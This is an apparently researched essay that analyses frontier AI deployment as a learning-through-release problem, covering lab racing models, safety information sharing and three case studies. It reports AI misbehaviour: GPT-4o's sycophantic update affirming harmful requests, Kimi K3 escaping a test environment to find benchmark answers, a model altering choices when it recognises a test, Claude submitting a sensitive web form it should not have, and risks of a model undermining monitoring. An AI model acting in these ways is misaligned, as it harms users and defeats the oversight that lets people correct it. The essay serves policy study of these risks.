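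The case with a shared loss of 7 resembles what leading developers say about themselves. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms, in which the most advanced technology either firm has determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high compared with the profit from a further advance, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. Both stop at a definite point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

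Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. This can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early. The firms then free-ride on each other's restraint, much as Bolton and Harris's players free-ride on each other's trials.

### Racing for a prize

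In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competition might push developers to move than would be best for them jointly. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. Otherwise, every lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as one of those businesses. Arriving a year before two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning leadership from a third to 55%.

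Going more slowly gives safety researchers time to learn. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Labs that decide together accept the month if V is at least r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A lab that decides alone accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs (three), π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half), and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (0.075). The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other term is the value to a lab of taking the prize from its rivals. The industry gains nothing from this, because some lab always wins the prize. The right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the standard the labs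 would use if they decided together.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab slows to 0.06%, its rivals slow only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Extra safety work also helps less than it might, because the racing labs respond by speeding up. If every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to about 54%.

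Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the results are how the other rows compare with it. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The common rule is also best only for the three labs, because Gan leaves out what consumers would gain from earlier AI and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe. Including the consumers' gains would raise the best speed, while including the losses outside the labs would lower it.

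The labs racing in this model know the hazard from the start. Their researchers learn how to reduce it, but nobody tries a system to find out whether it is dangerous, so the model has no exploration in the bandit sense.

The labs in Gan's model also each choose one speed and keep to it, so none can respond when a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speeds continuously, and finds that the danger can then be enough to make them hold back without government intervention. Risk arises when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a level of safety that rises steadily. At low risk, the firms can only race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety. At high risk, they can only keep pace, provided they use simple strategies that depend on current positions. But if each firm can hide new capabilities until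 it deploys them, cooperation is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Whether real developers are closer to this model or to Gan's therefore depends partly on how much they can see of one another's capabilities.

### What developers share and what they keep private

Developers share some of what they learn. A model's public system card describes which tests the model went through and some of the results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors. The tested models were already in public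 use, so the findings could improve later releases but not prevent the original ones.

Governments receive some safety information that rival developers don't. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the law exempts those reports from public-records requests, and the state's summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymous. Rivals may therefore learn that an incident occurred only after a delay and with little detail.

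The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and an outside auditor at each company. As Gan notes, it doesn't require them to publish the audits, and it sets no limit on speed. Developers also keep most of their training methods and many details of their unreleased models private.

Developers have reasons to report failures less readily than successes, since disclosing a failure can bring lawsuits, frighten customers and reveal weaknesses to attackers. Nobody has measured how many failures stay hidden. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused an internal model, though it could probably have kept the pause secret. The Hugging Face incident would have been harder to hide because it had victims outside the company.

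A rival's silence is therefore like a clean result from a test that misses many harmful systems. If developers report only half of their failures, silence lowers a 30% chance of harm only to 18%, even when the rival's trial would have exposed any harm.

Fear of competition law may also keep developers from sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the labs that collaborating on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what the law allows. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Both views could be partly right, because developers could use the same meeting to exchange safety results and to agree to compete less.

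### Does sharing make deployment safer or faster?

If five developers are about to release systems with the same flaw, shared results can reduce five failures to one, but only if one developer releases first and the others wait long enough to see what happens. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that would address this problem directly. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of those developers pause if any model fails.

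A rival's apparent success can have the opposite effect. Suppose a new kind of system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each developer's private test is right 70% of the time, and a developer releases its system if it is more likely to be safe than not. The developers decide one after another, and see earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. Once releases outnumber refusals by two, the next developer releases its system even if its own test indicates danger, because two good results outweigh one bad one. Every later developer does the same, so their decisions add no new information, which economists call an *information cascade*. If the system is dangerous, a cascade towards release happens 16% of the time. If 21 developers pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

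Real outcomes would eventually break such a cascade, but if a harm took years to appear, the cascade would last until then. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reports that people keep imitating their predecessors, at least for a time, even when each person who picks an option makes it slightly less rewarding for others.

The kind of information developers share therefore matters a great deal. Rivals learn from a launch that a company was willing to release a system, while test results and incident reports help them see why they might not want to release their own. Developers may use even good safety information partly to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

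In Gan's model, sharing advances in capability slows labs down, although one might expect it to speed them up. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that their publications also reach foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger that AI systems pursue goals of their own, but publishing capability research could help people who want to misuse it.

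The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development rely on shared learning as well as restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach people much about alignment, but that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, developers already have arms worth studying and need time more than new arms. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, report incidents and check that the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Such evaluators could shorten the delays that make cooperation hard in Fudenberg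 and Koh's models.

Anthropic tries to set an example for rivals by publishing safety methods they can adopt, and it thinks it has more influence when it leads the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that being in the lead also speeds the field up.

Few developers want to slow down alone. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of progress. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The Trump administration objects that China would not pause, according to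 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is a reason to doubt that an American slowdown would bind everyone, but it doesn't apply to sharing news of failures. The White House has since taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, through which each side could learn of the other's mistakes without either having to slow down.

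## Three deployment decisions tested against the assumptions

A developer can update a chatbot, publish a model's weights, or give a new model to its own researchers. All of these are releases, but some are much easier to take back than others. In the opening example, one period of use always revealed a bad system, and withdrawal always worked. Suppose instead that a developer notices and fully withdraws a bad system after one period only with probability r, and that otherwise it does harm for all ten periods. Trying the system is then worth

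0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1 + 9(1 − r)) = −2 + 5.4r,

which is positive when r is above about 37%.

The table shows whether the eight assumptions hold for OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's 2026 release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, and Anthropic's use of its strongest models in its own AI research.

| Assumption | GPT-4o update | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | AI research inside Anthropic |
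|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of repeatable arms | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Stationary payoffs | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Prompt feedback | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Independent arms | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Bounded losses | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| No lasting effects | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Information only from pulls | Not met | Not met | Not met |
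| One decision-maker | Partly met | Not met | Not met |

Counting the entries would be misleading, because a failed assumption can help the developer, as when tests reveal a danger before release.

### Updating a chatbot: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports users' complaints that ChatGPT was even supporting delusions.

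OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company went with its figures over the expert testers' impressions.

By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for about five days.

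Under bandit reasoning, an update like this is worth trying. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so each lasted roughly 75 days. If a good update gains 1 per day for 75 days and a bad one loses L per day for five days, trying one is worthwhile when the chance that it is bad is below 75/(75 + 5L). That threshold is 94% if L is 1, but only 13% if L is 100.

A smaller first stage could do much better. Suppose L is 100 and OpenAI gives the update to 1% of users for the first five days. If this trial reveals a bad update, the threshold rises from 13% to 93%. If it doesn't, and everyone then gets the bad update for another five days, the threshold is about 12%, slightly worse than without the trial.

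OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, and it failed because ratings measure whether people like a reply, not whether it is good for them. A bandit algorithm that learned from thumbs-up ratings would probably have kept the update. OpenAI thinks these ratings helped cause the flattery, because it had started using them as a training signal and they can favour agreeable answers. Adding users to the test would not have fixed this. A standard comparison of about 700 replies from each version, scored for flattery, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of excessively flattering replies from 10% to 15%.

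The reversal was quick partly because the old version still existed and people hadn't had time to get used to the new one. This is why the table marks the menu as fixed. Payoffs were less stable. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the same amount of flattery could do more harm in 2025 than in 2024.

Returning to the old model also couldn't undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, taken from Bloomberg, in which a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them. Someone who had an eating disorder might have acted on that reply. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one in a million of them to do something seriously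 harmful, that would be 500 people. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of the real number.

The table still marks losses as bounded, because harm on this scale would not stop society from benefiting from later updates. Some people would object that a more helpful chatbot can't compensate for a death. The users who were harmed also didn't choose to take part in a trial, although OpenAI's reputation suffered too.

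A supporter of learning through release would point out that public use exposed in three days what OpenAI's tests had missed. The company then added tests for sycophancy and said it would consider behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch, even without precise measurements. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)). A critic would reply that the expert testers had already noticed something, so OpenAI could have investigated before releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people.

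The critic is right about the full release, since a few hundred well-chosen conversations would probably have been enough. But the supporter is right that OpenAI didn't know what to look for, and some form of real use may have been the easiest way to find out. OpenAI's plan to add a testing phase in which volunteers give direct feedback before a launch addresses both points.

### Publishing a model's weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

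Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, run and change them, and the company can't get the copies back. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Aidan Clark, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

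Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Franzen expected the model to become the best open-weight model in the world (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Moonshot has since published the full weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

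Moonshot's main stated worry was hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It therefore removed security-related material from the model's training. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The published version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, its July predecessor, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

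*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's other reasons. Moonshot said that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, that open access helps defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually.

This compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, but an attacker can't use a closed model as freely, because its developer can monitor users, ban them and improve its safeguards. The American company Thinking Machines used a stricter standard for its own open-weight model, Inkling, asking whether publication would add material risk beyond the open models people could already download (Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*). K3.1 Pro might pass that test too, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's benchmark. But neither standard limits the total risk. If a standard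 lets each new open model beat the previous best by five percentage points, ten releases can add 50 points.

Publishing weights makes r zero from that moment. In the opening example, this lowers the highest acceptable chance of a bad system from 91% to 50%. If a bad system does ten times as much harm per period as a good one does good, the highest acceptable chance is about 9%.

A developer can restore part of r by first offering the model on its own computers, where it can still withdraw the model, and publishing the weights only if nothing goes wrong. If one period of hosting is as useful as publication, r becomes the chance that hosting or testing exposes a bad system in time. The plan is then worthwhile when that chance is above 37%.

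Testers can learn a lot about a model during such a stage, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A developer could have delayed publishing the weights in response to these findings.

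Flaws that surface more slowly require a longer hosted stage before the weights are released. Under the exponential delays used earlier, a flaw that takes three months on average to surface has only about a 12% chance of doing so in the 12 days between K3.1 Pro's launch and the deadline for its weights. Six weeks would raise that chance to about 37%. For a flaw that takes five years on average, hosting would have to last more than two years to reach the same chance. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot published K3's weights. In August, the month after the weights were due, K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

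Hosting a model also can't show what people will do after they change its weights. Thinking Machines therefore trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found in tests that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. The company also proposes an intermediate stage in which outsiders can retrain a model on its computers, where it can still monitor them and revoke access. If retraining removes safeguards during this stage, it would also remove them after the weights are published, so this stage is a much better test of publication than ordinary chat.

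Waiting also gives defenders time, as in the earlier example of a system that finds software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this time to fix flaws with the help of closed models. But however long a developer waits, it can't recall the weights after publishing them or control any harm that appears only afterwards.

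The table marks feedback as not met because Moonshot can't observe private copies, though researchers and victims will report some problems. Losses are only partly bounded. Most cyberattacks cause limited damage, but a developer can't stop a series of them by turning the model off.

A supporter would say that people can learn things from published weights that they couldn't learn from a hosted service. As Thinking Machines points out, open weights helped researchers discover how easily a model's tendency to refuse can be removed. A critic would say that the developer can no longer act on what is learned after publication, and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. The best answer to both is to give researchers controlled access to the weights first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's assessed risk. Practice is far behind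 such proposals. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the standards it proposes, while most met none.

### Using a model for AI research inside the company

A company that gives a model to its own staff can watch it closely and switch it off, which should make r high. But in AI research, unlike most internal work, the model may help write the tests, the monitoring software and the training code for its successor. A serious failure could therefore damage the company's ability to notice and correct failures.

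Anthropic has raised its published estimate of this danger. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low", but higher than for previous models. In August it raised its estimate for high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November it also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, Help Net Security reported.

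The August report also covered Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its researchers and saw no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. Today's models therefore probably have less opportunity to do lasting damage through research than later ones will.

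Keeping a model inside the company isn't the safe option in the bandit sense. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers internal use more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. It treats reversible and irreversible dangers separately and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind. The table marks lasting effects as partly met because a company can restore old code but may be unable to recover from a failure that compromises its backups or its control of the model.

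Basic bandit reasoning recommends internal use, because the company can start small and stop quickly. If r is 99%, the trial in the opening example is worth 3.35, nearly the full 3.4. But that assumes an uncorrected failure costs only 1 per period. Suppose a failure that the company can't correct costs 1,000 more. The trial is then worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1 + 0.01 × 1,000) = −2.6,

and r has to be above 99.4% to make it worthwhile. To establish this from experience alone, at 95% confidence, a company would need about 530 bad systems and would have to withdraw every one of them successfully. Even then, its experience would come from weaker systems. Anthropic relies partly on its record with earlier models, while listing the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limits of its argument.

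Waiting can therefore be valuable even if it reduces the danger only slightly. Suppose good AI would double the value of life for the next 100 years, and a catastrophe would end everything. Three more months of testing would lose 0.25 years of those gains, so the testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25/200, or about one in 800. If good AI would also remove other dangers that have a 1% chance per year of ending everything, the reduction has to be more than about one in 270. If rivals press ahead in the meantime, waiting may not reduce the overall danger.

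Deploying the model in stages can keep many failures reversible. The company can first limit the model to small tasks in a closed environment, have people check its code, and keep copies of earlier code and models where the new model can't change them. It can also have people or older, better understood systems run the monitoring, so that a failure in the new model doesn't also disable the monitoring. Anthropic already uses closed environments, monitoring and code review. These precautions slow the work, and much of the value of an AI researcher comes from letting it work alone.

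Staging works less well if the model behaves differently when it has little power or recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own measurements suggest Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of test conversations. Staging also can't recall a stolen model or make people forget a discovery that turns out to be dangerous.

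A supporter of internal use could argue that it is the smallest and best-monitored trial available, and that it also speeds up safety research. They could cite Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The cases had minimal impact, and Anthropic could study them while the stakes were low.

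A critic would answer that a company can correct small failures, so they are little evidence of what would happen in a failure that impairs the company's ability to make corrections. The people at risk also have no say. Anthropic compared an AI model to a mountain guide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objected that people can choose not to climb a mountain, and compared the public to passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine.

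Outside review could give the public some protection, but it has been limited so far. Three staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators deeper access, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Reviewers with that access could test whether the company can still stop and replace a model after it has worked on the company's own code, which a record of small, corrected mistakes can't establish.
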